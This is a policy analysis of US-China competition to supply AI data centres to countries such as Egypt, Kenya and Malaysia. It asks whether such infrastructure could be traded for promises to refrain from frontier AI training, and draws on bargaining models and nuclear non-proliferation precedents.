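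## Competing American offers and the bargaining room of recipients

A government can refuse a Chinese condition more easily if someone else will build what it wants without that condition. The United States has tried to offer that alternative in AI since 2025, with mixed results. The most revealing test so far came in Egypt in 2026.

### Huawei's bid in Egypt

The Egyptian government invited bids to build AI data centres for the armed forces, surveillance and other public services. Huawei responded with its 12-month plan for 2,008 Ascend chips. Bloomberg, which had seen the documents, reported on August 26 that Huawei's partner was iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company. Both companies have been on an American trade blacklist since 2019. In a 102-page presentation, they offered to use Egypt's national population database to identify people and vehicles.

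The order was small, but it would be the first known export of Ascend chips, so Egypt had something Huawei wanted. A person familiar with Huawei's approach told Bloomberg that the company's strategy in Africa largely follows Beijing's diplomatic relations with each country. If so, Beijing might be able to influence the terms of such a sale even without lending money.

When American officials learned of the bid, the State Department asked Nvidia, Microsoft and the chip maker AMD about forming a consortium to compete with it. A day after the Bloomberg report, none of the three had confirmed taking part, and Egypt had not chosen a winner, according to Channel Insider. Washington could also apply pressure. Exports of AI chips to Egypt have needed American approval since 2023, and the Trump administration has warned other countries that using some Huawei chips without its permission could bring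 legal penalties. Bloomberg could not establish whether American officials had repeated that warning in Cairo.

Xi arrived in Egypt on September 1 for his first visit in a decade. The next day he and President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi issued a joint statement promising more cooperation on data centres, cloud computing and semiconductors. Egypt also declared its support for WAICO. Queiroz (2026) points out in *China e Egito fecham aliança para data centers, chips, IA* that the two presidents gave no sums, company names, computing capacity or timetable.

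Reports differ on whether China and Egypt signed anything about AI. Queiroz says they signed more than 20 documents during the visit, including some on AI. An AFP report in Estado de Minas, *Egito pretende construir centro de dados de IA de US$ 1 bilhão* (2026), says Xi and Sisi promised to cooperate on AI and technology but signed no agreement. Both could be right if the documents set out general cooperation and AFP meant that no contract was signed for a particular project.

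### A separate project with Nvidia technology

On September 8, three companies agreed to build what they called Egypt's first sovereign AI data centre. According to *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (Williams, 2026), Vodafone Business, part of the British phone company, will provide cloud services and bring in business customers. Cassava Technologies, Nvidia's main partner in Africa, will run the centre, and Elsewedy Electric, an Egyptian company, will build it and supply the power.

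Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindi, announced the project the next day. The goal is a 200-megawatt centre costing $1 billion, but the first phase is only 20 megawatts, at a cost of $200 million over three years.

This is probably not the project Huawei bid for:

| | Huawei's bid | The Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy centre |
|---|---|---|
| Main users | Armed forces, surveillance and other public services | Companies and government bodies that rent computing |
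| Chips | Huawei Ascend | Nvidia |
| First stage | 2,008 chips, using about 3.6 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| Planned time | 12 months | Three years |
| Status | No winner announced | Companies signed agreements in September 2026 |

Cassava Technologies' press release, *Launch of Egypt's First National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Factory*, describes a commercial service that rents out computing by the chip. A ministry could rent from it, and Egypt might then decide it no longer needed the data centres in the tender, but AFP does not report that the new centre replaces them.

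*Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) could easily give readers a different impression, that the State Department's consortium had beaten Huawei. In Lee's account, Huawei made a bid, Washington responded with a rival offer, Hindi met an American consortium, and Egypt soon announced a centre built on Nvidia technology. Lee writes for Alhurra, an Arabic-language outlet funded by the US government.

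Hindi met a different consortium. Telecompaper's *Egypt meets Heka Data and US consortium over integrated data centre* reports that the chairman of a company called Heka Data led the delegation. The Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk reported the meeting on September 3, five days before Vodafone and its partners signed their agreements. Those partners are not American, although Nvidia is. Al-Monitor's *Xi makes first Egypt visit in decade* (2026) confirms Huawei's bid for government systems and presents Egypt as caught in a dispute between the United States and China, with no winner.

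There is better evidence for Lee's argument that Chinese technology companies have many deals in the Middle East but few large ones. Alhurra's parent organisation found dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since 2018. The largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture. Many of the companies kept their terms private, so there may have been larger deals.

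Egypt does not appear to have announced a winner of the tender since August. It could still choose Huawei, because it wants more than one new site. *Egypt Plans Up to Seven ‘Mega Data Centres’, Targets Exports by 2030* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the government plans five to seven large data centres over the next four to five years. In November the American company Aedan Looking Glass and a Saudi-backed developer announced another AI centre, for $750 million, according to XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital* (2026).

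The Vodafone centre's goal is 200 megawatts, enough to run about 110,000 of Huawei's chips at their assumed power use. That is roughly as many chips as a leading company now uses to train a model. Egypt could therefore be giving something up if it promised not to host frontier training there, whereas it would give up nothing by making the same promise about Huawei's 2,008 chips.

But $1 billion is far too little to fill the site with chips. At the $67,000 per chip that Epoch AI's figures imply for Huawei's building at Horinger, 110,000 chips would cost more than $7 billion, and Nvidia chips would probably cost more. The $1 billion may cover only the buildings, power and cooling. By the time anyone paid for the chips, frontier training would probably need a much larger site.

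### Kenya's cancelled data centre

In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion data centre in Kenya. Joe Biden's administration presented the project as a model for its AI diplomacy in Africa. Akwagyiram reports that Kenya's president, William Ruto, confirmed in May 2026 that it would not go ahead.

Akwagyiram connects the failure to a wider problem with finance. Western developers pay more to borrow for African projects because lenders consider the continent risky, and African customers have less to spend than those in richer countries. Chinese policy banks are willing to take on more of the risk because Beijing expects a long-term benefit.

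The Kenyan government took on the debt for Konza, so Huawei could start work without first finding customers. Microsoft and G42 would have needed customers to recover their investment. Their project was cancelled, and it left Kenya with neither debt nor a data centre.

Finance may not have been the main obstacle, though. In *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target*, the technology analysis company theCUBE Research blames a shortage of electricity. A Chinese company building a site that large would have faced the same shortage, although China might have been able to help by lending for a power station too. Konza avoided the problem because it is small.

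Kenya's experience suggests that a government should not treat an announced investment as a finished one. If Ruto had turned down a Chinese offer in 2024 because Microsoft had announced a data centre, Kenya might have ended up with neither. The case is weak evidence that China could have built the same data centre.

### The American AI Exports Program

President Donald Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025, partly to make American offers easier to accept. The Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign customers. These include chips, data centres, models, security and applications for fields such as health care. The department can then give selected packages priority for government support, such as loans, loan guarantees and feasibility studies. The companies must still comply with American export controls.

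The programme resembles the Chinese approach in that a health ministry could buy a complete system instead of negotiating separately with a chip maker, a cloud company and a model developer, and an American state lender could help pay for it. But Washington can't order Nvidia or Microsoft to bid, as Egypt discovered when the State Department began looking for a consortium only after Huawei had submitted its plan.

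By early September 2026 the programme had produced no deals, according to theCUBE Research. This is one analyst's assessment, and the analyst's company sells advice to governments considering such deals, so it is less reliable than an official count. The Nvidia-based centre in Egypt came a few days later, but it seems to be a private venture.

TheCUBE Research also argued that a dollar bid without cheap finance could not compete in Egypt. The country has more than $165 billion in foreign debt and has doubled its currency swap with China. Yet within days Vodafone and its partners had agreed to build an Nvidia-based centre, whose services they expect companies to pay for. A police surveillance system has no such customers, so finance from Beijing may matter more for the tender than for the Vodafone centre.

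Washington has had more success by negotiating with individual governments over access to chips. In *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, Adeli (2026) treats the United Arab Emirates as the clearest model. In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the country into the same export group as close American allies, so it can buy advanced chips without applying for a licence each time. According to theCUBE Research, G42 had already removed its Huawei hardware and accepted American conditions on its staff.

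The G42 deal is the closest known example of a supplier providing AI capacity in exchange for a promise. The promise covered G42's suppliers and staff, but not how powerful its models could be. In return, the United States gave the Emirates access to more computing power, which eased a constraint on AI development.

Malaysia may be next to choose between the two suppliers. In 2025 its government disavowed a plan to use Huawei's chips, but in September 2026 it was considering them again for a $494 million national AI project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*.

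### American promises that Washington could undo

American suppliers depend on export licences, so their customers have to think about what Washington might do later. When the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026, it also authorised their release to specific trusted partners, according to a legal briefing cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. A government that wants American models therefore has to consider whether it would be one of those partners.

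A government that lost access to American models could still use Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, but it would have a weaker tool for testing its own defences. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test of Kimi K3 by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, while the leading American models completed 28.5.

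On November 20, 2026, Trump threatened to impose a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. He argued that China could eventually take over such sites and gain their computing power. The administration also wants the construction jobs and investment to stay in the United States, according to *Trump's data centre threat can throw a spanner in India's AI ambitions* (2026).

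India has much at stake. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have pledged a combined $67.5 billion there since October 2025, and Google plans a gigawatt-scale campus in Visakhapatnam. The Indian government has offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 to attract such projects. An American tax could cancel part of the tax holiday's benefit.

Trump has not turned the threat into policy, and its effect would depend on which projects the tax covered. Microsoft's data centres would be obvious targets. The Vodafone centre in Egypt might avoid the tax because its builders are not American, but they would still need Nvidia's chips and US approval to import them.

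The threat also conflicts with the exports programme. A company could receive an American government loan to build a data centre in Egypt and then pay an American tax for having built it. Even if the United States never imposes the tax, the possibility could discourage companies from making offers, since a large data centre takes years to pay for itself.

### What a rival offer does to a condition

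Suppose a government wants one AI data centre. After subtracting what it would pay, it values a Chinese centre at $40 million and an American one at $30 million. If neither supplier builds one, it gains nothing. China then demands a promise of restraint on frontier AI.

If China is the only supplier, the government loses $40 million by refusing. If the American offer has no such condition, it can refuse and take that instead, losing only $10 million. In general,

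most the government would give up = best offer with the promise − best offer without it.

The result changes with the American offer:

| Situation | Best offer with the promise | Best offer without it | Most the government would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is the only supplier | $40 million | $0 | $40 million |
| The United States sets no condition | $40 million | $30 million | $10 million |
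| The United States sets no condition, but its offer has a 50 percent chance of falling through | $40 million | $15 million | $25 million |
| Both suppliers demand the same promise | $40 million | $0 | $40 million |
| Both demand it, but a third supplier offers a centre worth $25 million without it | $40 million | $25 million | $15 million |

Suppose keeping the promise would cost the government $20 million in lost opportunities. The government would accept China's condition if China were the only supplier, but not if it could rely on the American offer. China would then have to improve its offer by more than $10 million, for example by cutting the price, to change the government's mind.

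An unreliable American offer, like the one in Kenya, gives the government less protection. If the government faced a 50 percent chance of ending up with nothing, it would accept the promise. A tax on American data centres would also help China. If the tax made the American centre $10 million more expensive, that offer would be worth only $20 million, and the government would give up as much as $20 million to keep the Chinese one, twice as much as before. Switching costs have a similar effect once the government has installed a Chinese system, because it would have to pay them before benefiting from the American offer.

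The American condition in the Emirates differed from the one in this example. If the United States required the government to remove its Huawei equipment, at a cost of $12 million, the American offer would be worth only $18 million. China could then ask for a promise costing up to $22 million. American demands about Chinese equipment can therefore make it easier for Beijing to attach its own conditions.

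The calculation changes if a government can use more than one data centre, as Egypt's plan for several suggests. Such a government would gain $70 million by accepting both offers. Refusing China's condition would leave it with only the American centre and cost it the full $40 million, just as if China were the only supplier. The American offer would reduce that loss only if the Americans would also build a second centre. If that centre were worth $20 million, refusing China would cost $20 million.

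Egypt might therefore still want Huawei's data centres enough to make a concession for them, even if it has announced a large Nvidia centre. This is more likely if Huawei would provide surveillance tools that the Vodafone centre would not. TheCUBE Research says neither side's bid restricts how Egypt may use the system, but there was no complete American bid to examine. According to Bloomberg, it was unclear whether Washington would set such limits.

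If both suppliers demanded the same promise, the government could no longer avoid it by choosing between them. It would accept the Chinese offer and come out $20 million ahead after the cost of the promise. The American supplier would lose the contract but could win it back by dropping the condition, because its centre would then be worth $30 million to the government.

China would have the same temptation if the American offer were the better one. Each side would therefore need to know that the other was keeping to the condition, which would be difficult if the promise appeared only in a confidential contract. A third supplier could also undermine the arrangement. In the example, the government could refuse both China and the United States if that supplier offered a centre worth $25 million without the condition.

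## Could infrastructure buy restraint on frontier AI?

The Emirati company G42 gave up its Huawei equipment to get American chips, so buyers sometimes accept conditions on the technology they use in return for compute. A promise not to train frontier AI is a bigger concession, and a supplier could get it only in fairly narrow circumstances.

A supplier can use infrastructure to buy restraint only if the partner would have a real chance of training frontier AI without the deal. Otherwise the supplier is paying for restraint that would have happened anyway. The partner must also value the infrastructure more than that chance, and expect to lose the infrastructure if it cheats. Someone must be able to detect cheating, and the infrastructure itself must not give the partner the capacity to train frontier AI.

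These conditions conflict. The governments with the best chance of building frontier AI already have money and electricity, so they need a supplier's help least. A larger data centre is a more attractive offer, but it also brings the partner closer to being able to train a frontier model.

A supplier may also struggle to tell which governments seriously plan to build frontier AI. If China started paying countries to give up those plans, a government that had none could announce a national programme and then offer to cancel it. China would need evidence that is expensive to fake, such as a signed power contract or a large order for chips.

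### What a government would give up

A government gains from accepting the condition only if

benefit lost by refusing > value of the frontier option + cost in autonomy.

The benefit lost by refusing is smaller when a rival supplier makes a similar offer without the condition. The frontier option is the chance to try for frontier AI later. Its value is

chance of success × gain from success − cost of trying.

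If this comes out negative, the government would not try, and the option is worth nothing.

The loss of autonomy is harder to put in dollars. It includes letting foreigners inspect data centres and admitting to voters that another country has limited the nation's technology. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) score a country's AI sovereignty by its control of data, compute, models and norms, weighting each by how much the government cares about it. They infer from Saudi Arabia's and the United Arab Emirates' large public investments that both countries give sovereignty a high weight and face looser budget limits than most. A promise of restraint would therefore probably be a greater sacrifice for them than for a government that mainly wanted working hospital software.

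The table compares a poor country that has no route to frontier AI with a rich one that has capital and power. The $34 million is the net gift in the $100 million network loan described earlier, assuming the government would otherwise borrow at 9 percent. The other figures are invented.

| | Poor country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit lost by refusing | $34 million | $1 billion |
| Chance of success | 0 | 5 percent |
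| Gain from success | Irrelevant | $200 billion |
| Cost of trying | Irrelevant | $6 billion |
| Value of the frontier option | $0 | $4 billion |
| Cost in autonomy | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Decision | Accepts and gains $24 million | Refuses |

The poor country accepts, but China gets nothing for its money, because the country would not have trained a frontier model anyway.

The rich country would want an offer worth more than $5 billion, which is over two and a half times the total Chinese loans and grants that qualified as aid in 2023. A cheap loan would not help much, since a rich oil exporter can borrow at good rates or pay in cash.

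The result depends heavily on the estimated chance of success. If the rich government thought it had a 3 percent chance instead of 5, the option would be worth nothing, and any offer above $1 billion would be enough. Officials could easily disagree by that much. A supplier might therefore do better by persuading a government that its programme will fail than by improving the offer.

The trade is most promising with governments between these two, which have some capital and power but a programme weak enough to give up in return for a good offer. Egypt may be moving into this group with its planned 200-megawatt centre, though it would still have to find several billion dollars for chips.

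### Four ways to arrange the trade

China could make the promise of restraint a condition of a loan, sell hardware suited only to inference, let a Chinese company host and run the compute, or supply chips and updates over many years.

| Design | Value to the partner | How the supplier can take it back | Checking the promise | Training capacity added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan tied to a pledge | The subsidy in the loan, and faster construction | Stop payment during construction; call in the debt later | Hard, because a bank cannot see what servers are doing | None if the loan pays for something else, such as a port |
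| Inference-only hardware | Enough compute to run existing models | Withhold repairs and updates | Hard without visits to the site | Some, if the partner can adapt the hardware |
| Compute run by a Chinese company | High for ministries that need a service, lower for a government that wants control | Close the account within minutes | Easy for the company, hard for other countries | Little that the partner controls |
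| Continuing supply of chips and updates | High, and it lasts | Refuse the next delivery | Possible if inspectors can count the chips | High, and it grows with each delivery |

A loan need not add compute. China Exim could finance a port and write the promise of restraint on frontier AI into the contract, much as the China Development Bank tied Argentina's railway to its dams. A power station would be a worse choice, because large training clusters need electricity.

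Inference-only hardware would rely on the fact that running a model requires far fewer connected chips than training one. Eight of Huawei's 950DT chips can hold one copy of a trillion-parameter model, so a ministry can run a service on many separate groups of eight. To train a model of that size from scratch, developers usually spread the work across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A supplier could therefore sell small groups of chips with only slow connections between them.

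The partner could later buy faster connections, though, and slow ones still allow some kinds of training. In one common method, a model produces many answers to a problem and learns from the best, so much of the work is inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a detailed proposal for a worldwide halt, acknowledges that its limits on training would work less well if developers relied more on inference.

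Locks on the chips themselves might help. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, mentions mechanisms that would stop exported chips from performing risky tasks, but calls the idea speculative. If a lock depends on software updates, the owner can decline to install them.

A Chinese company that ran a partner country's compute would notice a frontier training run, which would occupy a huge number of chips for months, and could refuse the job. But the company would see only its own machines, and the partner might be training on American chips elsewhere. Other countries would also have to trust the company's reports. A promise covering the whole country would therefore need a national count of AI chips, whoever supplied them.

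Hosting also has a political drawback. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most countries can realistically control inference, data and deployment, even though they cannot keep up with the leaders at training models. A government that let Alibaba run all its AI would give up control of inference as well.

Continuing supply is the most attractive offer, but it also adds the most training capacity. That capacity can grow even without new chips, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. *An International Agreement* uses an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. The training cluster in Huawei's Egyptian bid would need 6.4 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. After two years of this progress, it could match the result of that run in about eight and a half months, and after three years, in less than three months. The model would be well behind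 the frontier by then, so a promise not to train "frontier" AI might not cover it, even if people considered a model that capable dangerous when the government signed.

### What happens once the facility is built

A government that has accepted the trade still has to decide each year whether to keep its promise. It will do so while

chance of being caught in time × benefits still to come > gain from cheating.

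Suppose the partner government expects another $200 million of benefits from the arrangement and has a 60 percent chance of being caught if it cheats. Its expected loss from cheating is $120 million, so it would keep the promise if cheating would gain it $100 million. Ten years later, when only $50 million of benefits remain, the expected loss is $30 million, and it would cheat for the same $100 million.

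The economist Raymond Vernon called this kind of decline an "obsolescing bargain" in 1971. Before a foreign company invests, it can walk away and the host government needs it. Once the company has sunk its money into a mine or an oil field, the government can demand better terms. Yew and colleagues compare AI contracts with oil concessions in the Middle East, where the governments eventually took control of their oil.

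A government that seized an oil field could pump from it for decades, but AI chips typically last only a few years, according to *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a draft treaty article with commentary from If Anyone Builds It. This helps the supplier, which can ask again whether the partner has kept its word when the partner needs new chips. The commentary recommends stricter limits on exports of chip-making equipment, because a country could join the treaty, build its own chip industry and then leave.

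The supplier's leverage is weakest just after a large delivery, when the partner needs nothing more for years. Smaller deliveries would help. If China supplied 20,000 chips at once, the partner could immediately start a three-month training run on all of them. If China supplied 5,000 a year for four years, the same run would take a year on the first batch, giving inspectors more time to notice, and the partner would risk losing the other 15,000. But the partner would also wait longer for its data centre, so the offer would be worth less.

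The partner wants the benefits early, while the supplier wants to spread them out. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that a supplier could go back on its commitments and leave the recipient more vulnerable than before. A government that disbanded its AI programme would lose its researchers to other countries, so it could not quickly start again if China then cut its deliveries.

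### What nuclear bargains suggest

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, is the usual model for this kind of trade. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to sharing equipment and knowledge. Almost every country has joined, but many did so mainly because they did not want their neighbours to have the bomb or because an ally protected them.

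The nuclear comparison fails most clearly on what the country gives up. A country can renounce nuclear weapons and still have all the electricity a reactor produces, but renouncing frontier AI means giving up a commercial product that may be worth a great deal. O'Keefe likewise points out that AI chips have a much wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium.

Article IV also left a dispute over fuel. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb, much as the same chips can run a model or train one. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) examines the history of such efforts, and was written when American proposals included a "Gold Standard" for nuclear cooperation agreements. The United Arab Emirates accepted that standard in 2009, promising not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. It gained access to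 American nuclear technology, and a South Korean-led group built four reactors there.

The Emirati agreement is probably the most encouraging precedent, because a rich country gave up a sensitive technology and got what it wanted in return. But the Emirates had already announced in 2008 that they would not make their own fuel, so the agreement made an existing policy binding. The promise also required little sacrifice, because several countries sell reactor fuel and a power station can run on one load for a year or more. By contrast, a government that rents AI from abroad can suddenly lose access, as foreign users of Anthropic's models did in June 2026.

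The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea is a closer match for trading infrastructure for a halt. North Korea froze the reactors and the reprocessing plant that could supply plutonium for weapons. In return, an international consortium was to build two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003, and Washington arranged 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year in the meantime. North Korea had to satisfy inspectors about its past nuclear activities before it could receive the new reactors' key nuclear parts.

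The freeze on plutonium production lasted about eight years. The reactors fell far behind schedule, and the builders didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002. Two months later the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The consortium suspended the oil shipments and never finished the reactors. North Korea expelled the inspectors and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

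The 1994 Agreed Framework slowed North Korea's nuclear programme for a while even though neither side trusted the other, but it covered the known plutonium programme better than uranium enrichment. A promise about AI could fail in the same way if inspectors watched the Chinese-built data centre while the government trained a model in another one.

However, North Korea had a working programme to freeze, and inspectors could see whether the reactor was running. Most of China's partners have no frontier AI programme to freeze. From outside, a data centre that is training a model can look much like one that is serving customers.

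The most worrying evidence for anyone planning to offer infrastructure comes from civilian nuclear aid. *Spreading Temptation*, a 2009 paper by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, found that countries that received such aid were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the likelihood. In a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations, Fuhrmann gives the example of Iran, which secretly experimented with extracting plutonium between 1988 and 1992 using material from a Tehran research reactor that the United States had supplied in the 1960s.

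By analogy, China could help a country build an inference centre and train its engineers, and the country could later use both for a frontier programme. Similarly, in Singh and Sengupta's model, a country that has both data and compute gains some control over AI models even if it spends nothing on them directly.

Nicholas Miller takes a different view of nuclear energy programmes, arguing in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that they also create obstacles to getting a bomb. According to a policy brief based on the article, from Harvard's Belfer Center, countries with energy programmes are easier for intelligence agencies to watch and have more to lose from sanctions, which could cripple their power supply. Miller also warns that as the American nuclear industry shrinks, Washington loses some of its ability to use nuclear trade to enforce the rules.

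Both effects may be real. Civilian help makes a weapons programme easier to start, while dependence on foreign suppliers gives the state more to lose by continuing it. For AI, the balance would depend on what the partner receives. After a supplier leaves, trained engineers keep their skills and chips work until they wear out, but a hosted service stops immediately. Fuhrmann's warning therefore applies most strongly to training and large deliveries of chips, while Miller's argument applies most strongly to services that the supplier keeps running.

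### Proposals to share AI in return for restraint

O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, has proposed the best-known AI version of the nuclear bargain, "Chips for Peace". Member countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep dangerous AI from countries outside the agreement. The benefits could include subsidised access to models, dedicated inference capacity, help with local adaptation, or cash. They would compensate poorer members for the cost of following the rules.

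O'Keefe recognized the risk that a member could leave with the benefits. A government that had received chips and the parameters of a powerful model could break its promise and keep both. Sharing therefore has to help the recipient without making it safe to defect. Access to a model on someone else's computers does this better than a download, although it also leaves the recipient more dependent.

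Dennis and colleagues divide the benefits that could be shared into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the profits. They also cite research suggesting that some kinds of sharing could make a race worse. A country that is far behind may see no point in competing, but if the leader gives it technology that narrows the gap, it may decide that it can win. Sharing profits would not narrow the gap directly, though the government receiving the money could spend it on chips.

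Most other proposals combine a benefit with exclusion. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, discusses an international body that would certify countries' safety rules and whose members would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with certified regulation could import advanced chips. A country shut out of each new generation of chips would soon fall behind the frontier.

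The most far-reaching proposal, *An International Agreement*, would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, but allow members to keep using existing models and to build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Members would let inspectors track their chips, and countries outside the agreement would face export controls and eventually other forms of pressure. The paper concedes that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept it.

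These plans depend on control of the chip supply, which China does not have. O'Keefe notes that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. One Taiwanese company makes about 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Washington and its allies can therefore threaten to cut a country off from most of the world's AI hardware. Beijing can withhold Huawei's chips, but that may not matter to a government that can buy Nvidia's.

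Huawei's success abroad could make restraint harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to track AI hardware and keep the chip supply chain concentrated, so that they could limit training later if they had to. If Huawei became a large exporter of AI chips, governments would need Beijing's cooperation to track them.

A supplier can also reduce interest in frontier AI without asking for a promise. CNAS (2025) recommends that Washington help other countries get useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for their own frontier compute. China's free models may already have this effect. This approach costs far less than a formal bargain and needs no inspectors, but a recipient government could change its mind at any time.

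### A joint American and Chinese condition

The trade would be much stronger if Washington and Beijing both insisted on it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, so a government that refused both would have few other suppliers. It would lose nearly the full value of the infrastructure, instead of the difference between two offers. Neither supplier would need to offer more in return for the promise of restraint, because the promise would become a normal condition of sale.

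Other countries could reasonably call this a cartel. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* records objections to an earlier American export rule that seemed to imply some countries had to stay at least a generation behind the frontier. A joint rule would provoke the same objections, and Beijing would have to explain why it no longer believed that all countries had an equal right to develop AI.

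Such a deal would be easier to defend, and restraint elsewhere would matter much more, if the United States and China limited themselves too. A country with a hundredth of their compute is unlikely to catch up while they keep advancing. But if they stopped at a fixed level and that country's compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the recent world rate, then in less than four years it would match the compute they had used. If methods also kept improving threefold a year, it would need only about two years to catch up.

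The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed such a pause. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would make an agreement in 2029, stop advancing in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled how long the two countries would have reason to keep a pause like this. Both gain from a lower risk of catastrophe, but each is tempted to advance in secret. The agreement can hold while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperating.

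In Gan's example, one country starts six months behind the other and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the catch-up time falls to 5.74 months by month 24. That leaves less time to respond to a secret advance, and deterring one takes more monitoring. Cooperation makes sense for both sides only until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the exact months mean little, but even with cheaper monitoring, cooperation stops making sense well before the end of Plan A's five years.

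The two countries could therefore make better use of infrastructure by supplying other governments with chips in return for the right to count them and see how they are used. Accepting inspectors is a smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up frontier AI, and it would make a wider agreement easier to monitor. *An International Agreement* likewise allows members to keep their chips if inspectors can monitor them.

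Current diplomacy is not very encouraging. The two governments have proposed talks on AI risks, but MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the talks should remain a modest exchange of technical practices and exclude export controls. A joint condition on sales to other countries would make export policy central to the negotiations.

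According to an August 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the US State Department had drafted a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong both to Pax Silica, its group for AI supply chains, and to a competing framework. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and China's WAICO. Reuters could not establish when the letter would go out or whether it would change. The letter would make loyalty to one supplier a condition of access, which would make it hard for the suppliers to agree on a common limit.

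In the same story, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering restricting overseas access to some of China's leading models. If it did, access would be something new it could offer selected governments, and it might also have its own reason to care who can train powerful AI. Reuters links the possible restrictions to China's national security agenda and does not mention restraint on frontier AI abroad.

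Even if Washington and Beijing were willing to make a deal, they would need a way to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that the plan explains how the two countries could see and destroy each other's compute but hardly covers how they would decide which training to allow. One Plan A author replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present. The gap would also matter for Egypt or Malaysia, because a government would hesitate to sign a promise whose meaning the United States and China could renegotiate without it.

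### Restraint without a promise

Most governments would not train frontier models even if nobody asked them to refrain. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) cites an estimate that the European Union's planned AI "gigafactories", together with France's own projects, will provide perhaps 2 percent of the world's compute in 2027. If the EU can manage only that, Kenya or Senegal has no realistic way to train a frontier model alone.

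The gap is also hard to close with a single large purchase. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At those rates, a government that can afford a frontier model today would need 16 to 150 times as much money to afford one in four years. By then it would also have to replace many of its chips.

A country that depended on Huawei would face an even tighter limit, because Huawei has so few chips to spare. China could decline to fill a large order and cite the shortage at home, probably truthfully. It would not have to write a political clause, send inspectors or abandon its policy of non-interference. For most countries along the Digital Silk Road, paying for a promise of restraint would add almost nothing to this limit.

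Scarcity is less reliable with the countries that matter most. The United Arab Emirates can buy American chips, so dependence on China does not hold it back. Smaller powers could also combine their resources. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a joint frontier project and cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. A country with no chance of building frontier AI alone might have a modest chance as a member, which it would give up by promising China never to take part in frontier training.

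Chip shortages can also end, since Huawei may eventually make enough chips to export in large numbers and would then have a commercial interest in selling them. Better methods could bring dangerous capabilities within reach of much smaller clusters. In either case, a government held back only by a lack of chips would have made no commitment to stop.

That is the best argument for buying promises now, while the option to train frontier AI has little value and governments might give it up for little in return. But a promise made now would come under strain just when it began to matter. Chad broke its promise about oil revenue once the money was flowing. A government that had promised not to train frontier AI would face the same temptation once it could afford to, with its Chinese data centre already running.
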